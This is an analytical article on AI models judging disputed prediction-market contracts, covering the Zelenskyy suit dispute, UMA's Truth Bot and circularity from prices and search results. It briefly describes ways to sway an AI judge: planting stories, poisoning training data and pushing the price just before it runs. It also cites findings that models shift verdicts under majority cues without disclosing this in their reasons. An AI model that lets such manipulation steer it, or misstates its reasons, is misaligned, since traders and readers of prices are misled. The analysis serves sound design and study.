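# AI models as judges of disputed forecasts and prediction markets: circularity and reliability when the judge has seen the dispute

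## How disputed forecasts are settled, and where AI judges come in

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as elections, ceasefires, football scores or what a president wears to a summit. In forecasting contests, people make similar predictions for points or prizes. In both, someone must decide afterwards what happened. This official decision, the *resolution*, determines who gets paid or how a forecaster scores. Most resolutions are routine, but a small share lead to disputes over millions of dollars. Researchers, investors and the exchanges have begun to ask whether a language model could settle those disputes, or at least help. A model used this way, together with its prompt and any tools it has, is called an *AI judge*.

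An AI judge has often seen the dispute already. A disputed contract has a public price, the dispute produces articles and forum threads, and the model may have learned from both in training. Its verdict can then repeat the verdict people expected. This problem is *circularity*, in which the verdict is based on information that itself depends on the expected or actual verdict.

### What the price of a contract measures

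The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Steptoe's *It's Not On The House* (2026) explains that traders bet against one another rather than against a bookmaker. The price they trade at can therefore be read as a probability. Someone who gives the event a 30% chance values the contract at 30 cents, so she expects to gain on average by buying at 20 cents or selling at 40. When many people with different information trade this way, they push the price towards a collective estimate.

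On 17 April 2025 Polymarket, a large crypto-based exchange, opened a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before June. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview*, part of a community-written history of the affair, Yes shares traded at around 6 cents that month. Traders reasonably thought a suit unlikely, since Zelenskyy had told a reporter in the Oval Office in February that he would wear one when the war was over.

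A contract's price estimates the chance that the exchange will resolve it to Yes, which can differ from the chance of the event. A Yes share pays a dollar if the contract resolves to Yes, whether or not the event took place. Suppose the event has probability *p*, the resolver misses a real event with probability *a*, and the resolver declares an event that never happened with probability *b*. A Yes share is then worth *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b* dollars. With *p* at 60%, *a* at 10% and *b* at 5%, that comes to 56 cents. For a football score, both error rates are close to zero, so the price is a good estimate of the chance of the result. For a loosely worded contract, the error rates can affect the price more than the event's probability does, and once the event is over and the evidence is public, the price forecasts only the resolver's decision.

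### Who decides

Kalshi, an exchange under the US derivatives regulator, decides outcomes itself. Each contract comes with *resolution criteria*, the written rules on what counts as each outcome and which sources decide it. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, this takes from one hour to more than twelve after a market closes, depending mostly on when the named source publishes. An Outcome Review Committee of board members backs up the staff. If Kalshi judges an outcome impossible to resolve, it can also use the last traded price as the resolution and pay everyone accordingly, as Shepstone (2026) describes in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. It did so in February 2026, when the rapper Cardi B danced and perhaps mouthed lyrics in the Super Bowl halftime show and traders could not agree on whether she had "performed". Yes holders got 26 cents and No holders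 74.

Sites that run on points or play money have relied more on the people who write the questions. On Manifold, whoever creates a question normally resolves it, though moderators can step in. Metaculus, which scores forecasts and has no trading, lets users write questions, but its own administrators make the official resolution. Unlike most resolvers, a question's author knows what she meant by it.

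Polymarket's main international exchange relies on outsiders to settle its markets. In crypto jargon, an *oracle* is the person, vote or system that reports a real-world outcome to a market. An *optimistic oracle* accepts a proposed answer unless someone pays a deposit to dispute it in time. Polymarket uses the optimistic oracle of a protocol named UMA, and describes the current procedure as follows.

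1. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a deposit, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong, or too early, loses all of it.
2. For two hours anyone may dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands, and the proposer recovers the deposit with a reward on top.
3. A first dispute throws out the proposal and opens a second round with a new one.
4. A second dispute sends the question to the holders of UMA's token. They argue for 24 to 48 hours on the chat service Discord, where anyone can submit evidence, and then vote for about 48 hours.

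An undisputed contract settles about two hours after the first proposal, while a disputed one takes four to six days. Few contracts go through *escalation*, in which a case moves from a quick automatic stage to a slower one involving people. A Polymarket spokeswoman put the share at 0.2% in a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Mint ran as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. But the number of disputes is growing. By May 2026, traders had disputed more than 1,150 contracts that year, already more than in all of 2025.

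Voters with more tokens have more weight, and nobody sees anyone else's vote until polling closes. Voters in the minority lose a little of their stake, 0.1% according to Polymarket Guide's *Accusations from the "Yes" Side*. The theory is that people trying to match a majority they cannot see will choose the most obvious common answer, which is usually the true one. This works when the truth is plain, but otherwise a voter does best by guessing how the others will vote, and precedent or a hint from the exchange may guide that guess better than the evidence does. The human system is therefore somewhat circular even without AI, and some voters hold bets on the contracts they judge.

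Polymarket can supply such a hint itself by publishing a clarification of the rules during trading. Shepstone cites an analysis that found no case of UMA's voters overturning one. A story in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests that the voters can also influence Polymarket. In March 2025 a group of traders pressed the voters to find that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, though no deal existed. Two minutes before voting ended, a Polymarket employee said that the answer should be No. That was too late to change the vote, so the company reportedly changed its own opinion to Yes, and Yes took 99%.

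Two kinds of Polymarket contract skip the token vote. According to Shepstone, the company's own markets team settles contracts on its separate US exchange. Polymarket settles bets on whether a crypto price will rise or fall over a set period by comparing two average prices from Chainlink, a data feed. This requires no interpretation, so the same prices always give the same result.

### The suit

The disputed contract followed one from April. It opened on 22 May 2025 and covered the period to the end of June. Its criteria, as copied on Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, required authentic photographs or video of Zelenskyy "wearing a suit", taken within those dates. The resolution source was "a consensus of credible reporting", and the text did not define a suit.

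On 28 May Zelenskyy appeared in Berlin in a black jacket and trousers, and UMA's voters decided that this was not a suit. On 24 June he wore what seems to have been the same outfit to the NATO summit in The Hague, in front of far more cameras. Polymarket Guide's *The NATO Dispute* collects the press coverage. One headline said he had swapped fatigues for a "black suit", but the article listed a black jacket, trousers and shirt. The *New York Times* described a "black suit jacket", and *Politico* said he had worn a black suit.

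Both sides had a respectable argument. The Yes side argued that the criteria depended on whether the media believed the outfit was a suit, not on whether the voter did, as a member of UMA's community said in DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. The No side answered that the jacket was too stylised, that there was no tie, and that voters had already ruled on the same clothes. DL News found that most outlets reporting on the event had called it a suit, but by the count in the community guide, which leans towards No, only two credible outlets did. A menswear writer told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one.

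Yes lost all three votes by a wide margin. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that Yes received 7.26% of the vote on the dispute of 25 June, 6.00% on that of 30 June and 5.44% on that of 4 July. The voters needed three rounds because they can answer "not yet" but not "No" before a deadline has passed, and someone had filed the second proposal at 11:51 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June, minutes before the deadline. The last vote ran from 6 to 7 July, and the contract resolved to No on 8 July.

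Published accounts disagree, and most of the disagreements have simple explanations. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the contract resolved to Yes on 1 July and then flipped to No. Under UMA's procedure, that Yes was only a proposal, and a disputer blocked it. The date is probably in Greenwich time, since 11:51 p.m. on 30 June in New York was already 1 July in Greenwich. Astral Codex Ten reports that the voters changed sides several times, which does not fit three majorities above 92%. DL News reported $14 million at the end of June, 404 Media more than $160 million a few hours before the final ruling, and The Defiant $242 million in all. The figures differ because the total was still climbing, although Shepstone was still repeating the $14 million in 2026.

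The Defiant reports that more than 57% of the volume, about $138 million, was traded in the last six days, after the period for wearing a suit had ended. By then traders were forecasting UMA's decision rather than what Zelenskyy would wear. Polymarket Guide's *The Final Vote* reports that on 6 July UMA.rocks, a group that votes on behalf of many token holders, announced that it would back a 50–50 split, and the price of Yes rose from about 1 cent to 4. A split would have paid Yes holders 50 cents, so the new price implied roughly an 8% chance of that outcome. The photographs were the same the next day, but UMA.rocks switched to No, citing the risk of losing part of its stake.

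### Forecasting, deciding, and what there is to decide

The safeguards for a model that forecasts an event do not work for one that judges whether the event happened. Researchers who test a forecasting model try to keep it from seeing anything written after the date of the question, and they call a failure to do so *leakage*. A judge has to read what people wrote after the event, because that is where the evidence is, but when the outcome is contested, much of that writing is about the dispute.

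How much harm this does depends on the kind of dispute. Some disputes are about facts, such as whether Russian troops took a town or two governments signed an agreement. More evidence can settle these, so a judge that searches widely and reads carefully has an advantage. Other disputes are about what words mean. UMA's *What is a Prediction Market Dispute?* (2024) gives the example of a bet on whether Donald Trump will mention "The Wall" in a debate, in which he then says he has a picture of something on his wall. Everyone can read the transcript, but it doesn't settle whether the remark counts. Kalshi had a real case in January 2026, when a Netflix executive said "Warner Brothers" but the contract specified "Warner Bros". The contract resolved to No. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (June 2026) described traders disagreeing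 over whether a US–Iran memorandum was a "permanent" peace deal.

Sometimes the facts are clear but the source named in the contract has them wrong. On 12 November 2025, President Trump signed the bill that ended the government shutdown. A contract on when the shutdown would end relied on a government website that nobody updated until the 13th, so traders who had picked the 12th lost.

Disputes over meaning are the dangerous ones for an AI judge. No photograph can settle whether that jacket and those trousers made a suit, and the only texts that answer the question are opinions about the dispute and earlier rulings on it. A model that searches hard for a direct answer will find those texts.

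UMA recommends better drafting to prevent such cases. Astral Codex Ten reports that Polymarket's staff spend much of their time on drafting but never manage to specify every possible state of the world. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of which had ended in dispute, and asked whether each had been disputed. The best model got 57% right, compared with 50% for guessing. They infer that disputes arise more from developments in the world than from the wording. The result doesn't fully support that inference, since the models may have been poor at spotting bad wording, but it suggests that models can't be relied on to catch troublesome contracts in advance.

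### The argument for an AI judge

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, made the best-known case for AI judges in January 2026, in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. The publisher is a venture capital investor in the field, and Hall works with its research lab and advises technology companies, but the problem he describes is real. He considers resolution one of the biggest bottlenecks for prediction markets. When traders distrust it, he argues, they leave, or the price reflects both the event's probability and their guesses about the resolver. He points out that finance has had the same problem for years with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. Committees of large market participants vote on whether a default has occurred, and critics complain of opacity and conflicts of interest.

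Hall wants a resolver to be hard to manipulate, right most of the time, open to inspection before anyone bets, and neutral in a way that the losers can believe. He proposes that whoever creates a contract name an exact model version and prompt, and record both on a blockchain before trading starts. When the contract is due to be settled, that model runs with that prompt, consults the permitted sources and decides who gets the money. The model has no position in the market and cannot be bribed. To sway it, an attacker would have to corrupt the sources it reads or poison its training data long in advance, and Hall thinks both are harder than editing an online map or bribing a committee member.

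He concedes that models misread articles and invent facts, that attackers could plant stories in small outlets, and that using many different models and prompts would split traders among contracts that are hard to compare. He would start with low-stakes contracts and keep people in charge of choosing the models and deciding what to do when one is plainly wrong. He gives no accuracy figures but expects improving models to do well.

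His answer to the problem of errors is that a judge can be imperfect as long as it is predictable, because traders can allow for its habits. This protects traders but does much less for people who read the price to learn about the world. If everybody knows that a certain model interprets "suit" narrowly, the Yes price falls, and a newspaper that quotes it as the chance of a suit misinforms its readers. The price blends the chance of a suit with how the model is expected to rule, which is the same problem Hall complained of at the outset when token holders were the judges.

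His list of dangers is also incomplete, because the threats to the judge's evidence that he considers come from attackers. But reporters covered the suit dispute in good faith, and their coverage was all over the web within days. A model with a search tool would have read it alongside the reports from The Hague.

### The jobs a model can do

Hall's version, in which the model is the *sole judge*, is the most ambitious of several. A model can also be an *adviser*, whose answer the human resolvers see and may ignore. It can be a *proposer*, which gives the first answer in an optimistic oracle, and people can then dispute that answer. Or it can be a *juror*, with one vote alongside those of other models or people.

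Kalshi now uses an internal AI agent called Harrison, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, as an adviser, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*, which draws on a Bloomberg interview from June 2026. Harrison reviews draft contracts for loose wording. When a market ends, one employee enters an outcome, a second makes an independent determination, and Harrison checks whether both match its own suggested answer. Hard cases, such as a Supreme Court ruling, are escalated and can reach the chief regulatory officer. How much Harrison's check adds depends on whether staff see its answer before giving their own.

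A program can propose resolutions on Polymarket, since the exchange accepts proposals from anyone who posts the $750 deposit. The risk is that a mistake nobody notices within the two-hour window becomes the resolution.

Wen and colleagues tested five models separately as replacements for the token-holder vote on 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted as its decision. The researchers concluded that models would serve better as assistants to the human vote than as a replacement for it.

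Neither Kalshi's procedure nor Polymarket's lets a language model make the final decision. The Block reported in 2026 that Polymarket was testing Protocol V2, a rebuilt set of contracts whose OracleAggregator component can take outcomes from UMA, Chainlink and other data sources. Test markets were to run until 30 October, and new markets were tentatively due to move to V2 on 2 November. The OracleAggregator could also accept an AI judge as a source, though The Block reported no such plan.

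In any of these jobs, a model's verdict is worth less if the model has had *exposure*, meaning contact with the question, the argument over it, its price or an earlier verdict. The price can appear in the prompt or on a page the model opens, and the model may then treat the traders' expectation as evidence about the event. A web search can return articles, forum threads and rulings about the dispute, either alongside reports of what happened or instead of them. The training data can also contain the question, the dispute and the official answer, so the model may repeat a memorized verdict while appearing to work one out.

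## When the market's price influences the verdict

The price is the simplest kind of exposure to study because it is a single public number. During a dispute, it reflects how traders expect the ruling to go, so an AI judge that takes it into account is using a forecast of its own ruling.

### A condition for an independent verdict

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a post of July 2026 from a company that builds decentralised computing for AI, gives independence a precise definition. A report is *credibly neutral* if, given the true answer and the state of the world, it does not depend on the market state. In symbols:

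Ŷ ⊥ θ | (Y, W)

Gensyn's example is a contract on whether it rains on Tuesday.

- Y is the true answer: it rained or it didn't.
- Ŷ is the judge's report, which may be wrong.
- W is the world state: the actual weather and all the evidence of it, such as gauge readings and news reports.
- θ is the market state: who has bet on rain, how much, and at what price.
- ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

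A further symbol, X, stands for the part of W that the judge may consult, such as three named weather services.

Suppose it rained, the services recorded it, and the judge reports "rain" 97% of the time in such cases. If the judge is neutral, that figure stays at 97% whether traders have staked a hundred dollars on "no rain" or ten million. A human proposer in UMA's system is not neutral, because she can see the market before she answers. Gensyn points out that neutrality is not enough, since a potato is neutral but useless for reporting the weather. Gensyn therefore also asks for accuracy, and argues that overturning a report with both properties should require a larger majority.

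The weak point is the boundary between the market state, θ, and the world state, W. Gensyn puts current prices in θ and everything outside the contract in W. But exchanges publish their prices, and news outlets repeat them. Polymarket has a data partnership with Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, as the Journal's investigation in Mint disclosed. Once an article mentions that traders put the chance of rain at 8%, that number is in W too. The formula tests whether θ matters while W is held fixed, which also holds the printed price fixed, so a judge that simply copied the price from a newspaper would pass.

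A stricter test would change the bets, let everything they affect change too, and check whether the report changed. The newspaper copier would fail that test. In practice, passing depends mainly on the judge's sources. Three weather services that print no odds are a safe choice, unlike an open web search. Gensyn proposes fixing the model and its prompt before the market opens, and claims only that this approximates neutrality. That claim is fair, because the proposal stops anyone from altering the judge after placing a bet but does not control what the judge reads.

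The definition also assumes that Y exists. Gensyn acknowledges that some contracts, including the one on Zelenskyy's suit, depend on a judgement call. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes another, on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The answer depended on whether official information or credible reporting should count. A judge in that position is especially tempted to look at the price, because it shows which reading other people expect to win.

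### UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot

UMA has built an AI system that deliberately consults the market's price. It launched the Optimistic Truth Bot in March 2025 to recommend resolutions for Polymarket contracts: Yes, No, 50–50 or "Too Early". *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025) reports that the first version sent a single query to Perplexity, an AI search service, and let invented facts through. UMA then added a checking stage that, among other things, flagged answers that contradicted Polymarket's prices. It later added a program that fetches data directly.

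1. A *router* classifies the question as being about an asset price, a sports result or something more general. It sends the question to a suitable solver, or to both if the classification is uncertain.
2. A *solver* finds an answer. One solver writes a short program that gets a crypto price from the exchange Binance or a score from a sports data service. The other uses Perplexity to search the web and must cite its sources, and a filter deletes any sentence without a link.
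3. An *overseer* checks the format and then the content. If Polymarket's live price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome, it marks the answer unsafe. It sends the router a hint about what went wrong, and the router tries again with a tighter prompt or another solver.
4. After four failed cycles the bot reports "Too Early", waits five minutes and starts again.

UMA presents the comparison with market prices as one of several ways the overseer validates a solver's answer. It mentions that, as a side effect, the comparison catches bad data feeds. If Binance returns a faulty number, the answer will clash with what traders believe. This makes sense for asset prices and sports results. Thousands of people watch a football match, and their bets reflect the score they saw, so the price is a second source.

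The bot only shadowed human proposers, posting its recommendations on X, and nobody's money depended on them. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) sums up the intended division of labour as "AI proposes and humans decide". *UMA's AI Experiment* (UMA, June 2025) put the bot's accuracy at about 78% across all markets and attributed most of the shortfall to caution, with the bot answering "Too Early" when the contract was ready to settle. UMA did not report how many of those answers came from the price check.

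UMA's bot ran only after a human had made a proposal, which served as a sign that evidence existed. UMA was also researching a version that would start by itself once the odds passed a certain level. The price would then have determined when the bot looked for an answer, as well as which answers it could give.

### A true Yes at 15 cents

Suppose an event has happened, but Yes trades at 15 cents because traders expect the resolver to miss it or to read the rules narrowly. The solver finds good evidence and answers Yes. The price implies an 85% chance of No, so the overseer marks the answer unsafe. The router tries again, the solver finds the same evidence, and the overseer rejects the answer again. After the fourth failure, the bot wrongly reports "Too Early" even though the event has already happened.

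If traders notice the evidence and bid Yes above 15 cents, the next attempt can succeed, and the price has only delayed the right answer. If they don't, the answer stays blocked for as long as the price is low. The rule never replaces Yes with No, so a blocked proposal leaves the contract open for a human proposer. If the rule did switch the answer to No and nobody disputed it, the contract would pay the wrong side.

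Retries could still cause a reversal by accident. A solver might correctly answer Yes nine times in ten and mistakenly answer No once in ten. The overseer rejects every Yes but has no price-based reason to reject a No. If the attempts are independent and the overseer finds no other fault, there is a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that a wrong No gets through within four cycles. Real attempts are not independent, since the same solver reads much the same pages, so the true figure would probably be lower. But a check that rejects errors in only one direction will favour the other if it runs often enough.

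A contract's price can differ sharply from what happened. One Polymarket contract was on whether Strategy, the bitcoin-holding company formerly called MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, the company sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. Polymarket argued in an official bulletin that nothing had confirmed the sale within the contract's period. During the dispute, Yes fell below 1 cent. The company's filing had already put the sale on record, so traders were forecasting that UMA's voters would require confirmation before the deadline. If a bot with UMA's rule had read the filing and answered Yes, its overseer would have blocked the answer.

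Whether such a veto makes sense depends on the solver's error rate. Assume that the price is a sound estimate of the truth and is based on different evidence from the solver's. A price of 15 cents then means Yes has a 15% chance of being right before the solver answers. If a solver that errs 5% of the time answers Yes, that chance rises to 77%, and the veto probably blocks a correct answer. If the solver errs 20% of the time, the chance rises only to 41%, and the veto helps. The veto is useful only when the error rate is above 15%, so the rule suited an unreliable early system better than it would suit a good one. In a dispute over meaning, the veto is hard to justify even for a weak solver, because the price is then an estimate of the ruling rather than the truth, and this calculation no longer applies.

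### What models do with a price they can see

UMA's veto is a written rule, so anyone can work out its effect. It is harder to know how a model responds when a price merely appears in its prompt or on a page it opens. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting, where following the price is often wise.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi contracts about whether a company would mention a certain word in its next earnings call. The model saw the previous call's transcript and recent news, and forecast a week ahead. It picked the right side 70.1% of the time from these texts alone, and 74.4% when the researchers added the market price without comment. When they told the model to take the price as its starting estimate and revise it, accuracy reached 78.2%, below the price's own accuracy of 79.8%.

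When told to start from the market's price, the model ended up on the other side in only 70 of the 856 contracts. It did best when traders were undecided. At prices between 50% and 60%, it was closer to the truth than the price in 17 of 30 disagreements, but at 70% or above, the price was closer in 13 of 14. A forecaster should therefore give weight to the price when traders are confident. A judge, however, can check the transcript for the word, and it loses that advantage if it defers to the price as a forecaster would.

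Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, also found that prices improve forecasts. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On questions taken from prediction markets, adding the price improved their system's score from 0.116 to 0.103 without web search, and from 0.085 to 0.075 with it. For a fair comparison, they had to block the websites of the largest prediction markets so that the search tool couldn't fetch prices itself. An AI judge with an ordinary search tool could find those prices unless someone blocks the sites.

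They also warn that access to prices can hide differences in forecasting skill. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested a range of models on 100 Kalshi events. On average, models that saw only market data did nearly as well as those that also saw news, and most forecasts stayed close to the price, though they were usually a little less extreme. A test of AI judges would have the same problem, because a judge that copied the closing price would look excellent on routine contracts, where that price is nearly always right.

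Experiments on models as judges have mostly tested the influence of crowd opinion rather than price. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested this by inserting false statements that most people favoured a wrong answer. Even DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoning model tested, lost a great deal of accuracy on questions of human preference. Reasoning models resisted the pressure better than ordinary models on factual questions, but not on questions of preference. Their written reasoning tended to start with an independent assessment and then gradually shift to the majority view. Whether a black jacket and trousers make a suit is closer to a question of preference than one of fact, so these results suggest that models may be easily swayed in the disputes that matter most.

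Newer models seem less suggestible, though not uniformly. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), one group of seven judges saw a cue that a majority preferred the worse of two answers. The cue changed between 1 and 15 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, depending on the judge. A price could have more influence than such a cue, because people have staked money on it, or less, because it is just a number. A judge's explanation may not show whether the price influenced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that false labels about a text's date or author shifted models' verdicts, yet the models never mentioned the labels in their reasons.

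### A simple model of the feedback

These experiments show that AI models respond to prices and majorities, but none measures how far an AI judge's verdict moves when the price moves. A toy model, whose numbers do not describe any real judge, illustrates why the size of that shift matters.

The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. On this scale 50% is zero, 60% is about 0.41, and independent pieces of evidence simply add up. Let *a* be the log-odds that the evidence alone would give, and let *b* be the weight that the judge puts on the price. Then:

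log-odds of a Yes verdict = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of the price)

Traders know how the judge works, and they set the price equal to the chance that it will rule Yes. The price and the verdict therefore have the same log-odds, *L*. Substituting gives *L* = *a* + *bL*, so *L* = *a*/(1 − *b*). The table shows the results when the evidence alone implies a 60% chance of Yes.

| Weight on the price (*b*) | Price at which the market balances |
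|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 31%, unstable |

If *b* = 0.5 and a contract opens at 50%, the price has log-odds of zero and doesn't affect the judge. The judge's own evidence gives a 60% chance of a Yes ruling, so traders bid the price up to 60%. But a judge that sees a price of 60% has a 65% chance of ruling Yes, so traders bid again, and the price rises to 65%, 67% and 68% before settling at 69%. It rises past 60% without any new information, because the judge counts its own evidence again after traders have already put it into the price.

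At *b* = 0.9 the same process multiplies the log-odds by ten, which turns modest evidence into near certainty. It amplifies mistakes just as much, so if the judge misreads the evidence and puts the probability at 40%, the price settles at 2%. An outsider who saw a price of 98% or 2% would conclude that the case was clear.

When *b* is above 1, the market no longer settles at the balance point. At *b* = 1.5, that point is 31%, and any small departure from it grows. A contract that opens at 35% rises to 37%, 41%, 46%, 54% and then towards 100%. One that opens at 27% falls to 25%, 23%, 19%, 15% and then towards zero. The evidence favours Yes equally in both cases, so the verdicts differ only because of the opening price.

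If the exchange publishes the model and the prompt in advance, as Hall proposes, traders can try different prices in the prompt and work out where the process ends without going through each step on the exchange. A trader could also exploit a judge that reads the price only once. At *b* = 0.5, pushing the price from 69% down to 20% just before the judge runs would cut the chance of a Yes verdict to 43%.

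The inflated prices depend on the assumption that the judge adds the price to its evidence as if it were new information. If the judge instead takes a weighted average of the two, (1 − *b*)*a* + *bL*, the market balances at *L* = *a*, or 60%, for any *b* below 1. Averaging removes the double counting, though a last-minute push on the price would still move the verdict. At *b* = 1, the judge only copies the price, so the market balances at any price.

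Economists have studied similar loops in which the price changes the event. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models financial markets in which part of the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value feeds back into the value, through channels such as the cost of credit. The strength of this feedback is below 1 in the model. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) applies the idea to politics, mainly to the market on whether Joe Biden would withdraw from the 2024 presidential race. The rising price there may have affected donors and party figures, but that effect is difficult to separate from the effect of polls and press coverage. In both cases, the price can become correct by changing the underlying value or event. By contrast, no price could change what Zelenskyy had worn once he had left The Hague, so a price that influenced the verdict could only make the verdict depend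 less on the facts.

### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

Some researchers have deliberately designed markets with this kind of loop, for questions whose answers nobody can check. In a *self-resolving market*, participants' payments depend on one another's reports. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents the best-developed design.

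1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and reports a probability.
2. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance whose report will be the last.
3. The last report takes the place of the real outcome. Earlier participants gain by moving the forecast towards it and lose by moving it away.
4. The last few participants receive a flat fee instead, because too little new information arrives after their reports to score them fairly.

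If *r* is the last report, *q* is a participant's report and *q*₀ is the report before hers, she earns *r* log(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)). Suppose she raises the forecast from 50% to 70% and the last report is 80%. Using natural logarithms, she earns 0.17. She would have lost 0.34 by lowering it to 30% and earned nothing by repeating 50%.

A participant could mislead the people after her and so pull the last report towards her own. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this is not profitable if enough later participants have independent information, because together they outweigh her. Each of them reduces her possible influence by a constant factor. The number needed depends on how informative each participant's knowledge is. With the paper's two information parameters both at 0.1, the formula requires 52 later reports to keep her expectation of the last forecast within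 one percentage point of her honest belief.

Under these conditions honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone. The proof also assumes that participants are perfectly rational, begin with the same beliefs, and have information that is independent of one another's once the truth is given. In another equilibrium, everyone repeats the same number regardless of what they know. The researchers consider this one less plausible because it pays nothing.

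A disputed contract meets few of these conditions. Everyone has the same photographs and the same rules, so fifty more traders do not bring fifty new pieces of information. Traders on an exchange also hold positions and can trade again to defend them, while participants in this design report only once. The proof therefore does not support letting an AI judge consult the price of a disputed contract.

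Experiments on simpler self-resolving markets have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, covers two of them. In a 2020 study by Ahlstrom-Vij, people estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and a self-resolving market did as well as an ordinary one. But so many participants failed the comprehension test that they may not have realised how their market differed from an ordinary one. In 2012, Slamka and colleagues tried three designs with a total of 78 people. The self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance. The review calls a market whose shares are worth only their closing price "a bubble without a fundamental value". Participants may report honestly in such a market because it is the obvious thing to do, but nothing outside the market rewards them for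 it.

Organizers have also settled markets at their final prices without planning to. Forsell and colleagues ran a market on which psychology experiments would replicate. When the replications took much longer than expected, they paid everyone at the final prices, and no participant objected. The review rightly points out that this isn't evidence for self-resolving markets, since participants traded expecting real results to decide their payments. Kalshi also settles unresolvable contracts at the last price, as it did for Cardi B's halftime appearance, but traders can know about this rule beforehand. If they become certain that Kalshi will apply it, a share is worth whatever its last price will be, so no price is more correct than another.

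### Contracts that refer to their own verdict

A contract's wording can also create circularity, even if the judge never looks at a price. Suppose a contract is on the statement "This contract will resolve to Yes". Either ruling would be correct, because the ruling itself determines whether the statement is true, so evidence cannot help the judge choose between them.

If the last word is changed to "No", neither ruling can be correct. A Yes ruling means the contract did not resolve to No, so the statement is false and Yes was wrong. A No ruling makes the statement true, so No was wrong. Paying both sides 50 cents would end the argument but not satisfy the wording, because a contract that ends in a split has not resolved to No either.

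References to the price can have the same effect. Suppose the question is "Will Yes close below 50 cents?" If traders are sure the answer is Yes, they bid the Yes share up towards a dollar, and the answer becomes No. If they are sure it is No, the share falls towards zero, and the answer becomes Yes. Because the cut-off is sharp, no closing price matches the payment it produces. If the judge instead ruled Yes with a probability of one minus the closing price, a price of 50 cents would match the expected payment.

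Nobody is likely to bet millions on such puzzles, but an exchange with an AI judge could create a more natural one by accident. For example, it might list a contract on whether a human panel will overturn any of the AI judge's verdicts in June. Suppose that by the end of the month the panel has overturned none, and this contract is the last one to settle. If the judge rules No, the panel upholds the verdict and No remains correct. If the judge mistakenly rules Yes, the panel has good reason to overturn the verdict, but doing so would make Yes correct. The panel therefore has no consistent way to correct a wrong verdict, even though the contract has a consistent answer.

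An exchange can avoid this problem when drafting contracts by refusing any whose outcome depends on their own price, their own resolution or the conduct of the judge that will settle them. If such a contract is listed anyway and has no correct answer, using a better model as the judge won't help. The exchange therefore needs a rule, set before trading starts, for contracts that cannot be resolved.

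## When the judge's web search returns the dispute itself

An exchange can less easily keep the market price out of an AI judge's search results than out of its prompt. A search can also return arguments about the contract and earlier rulings on it.

### One search, from question to ruling

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) describes every step of such a search by a system he ran on Kalshi contracts that had already settled.

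1. The program builds a query from a fixed phrase, "What is the result of this question", followed by the text of the contract's question.
2. It sends the query to Exa, a search engine that matches pages by meaning, and takes up to ten pages. It accepts anything dated up to one day after the resolution.
3. It bundles the pages' titles, addresses, dates and extracts into one packet. Nothing in the packet ranks a government release above a blog post.
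4. The model reads the question, the rules and the packet, which one version of the prompt describes as coming "from reputable sources", whatever the sources are. It must answer Yes or No, and give its confidence and reasons.

This design is sensible for a football score. For the contract on Zelenskyy's suit, the query would have been "What is the result of this question Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" The pages closest in meaning to that query are about the bet. The reports from The Hague contain the evidence, but many of them were about a NATO summit and mentioned the clothes in passing, so they would probably rank lower. The extracts could make this worse, because the sentence that best matches a question about the result is the one that reports how the contract resolved. Kota's prompt also tells the model to prioritize outcomes that have already occurred, and a reported ruling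 looks like such an outcome.

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes another design. One module rewrites the question to make its dates precise. A service such as Perplexity or Google's Gemini then searches the web, and the program collects the full text of the pages the service cites. With the full text, the model can read a quotation in context, but it can also see reader comments and links to newer stories.

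### What comes back besides evidence

A search on a contested contract can return at least five kinds of material that are not direct evidence of the event:

- The contract's own page shows the current price next to the rules.
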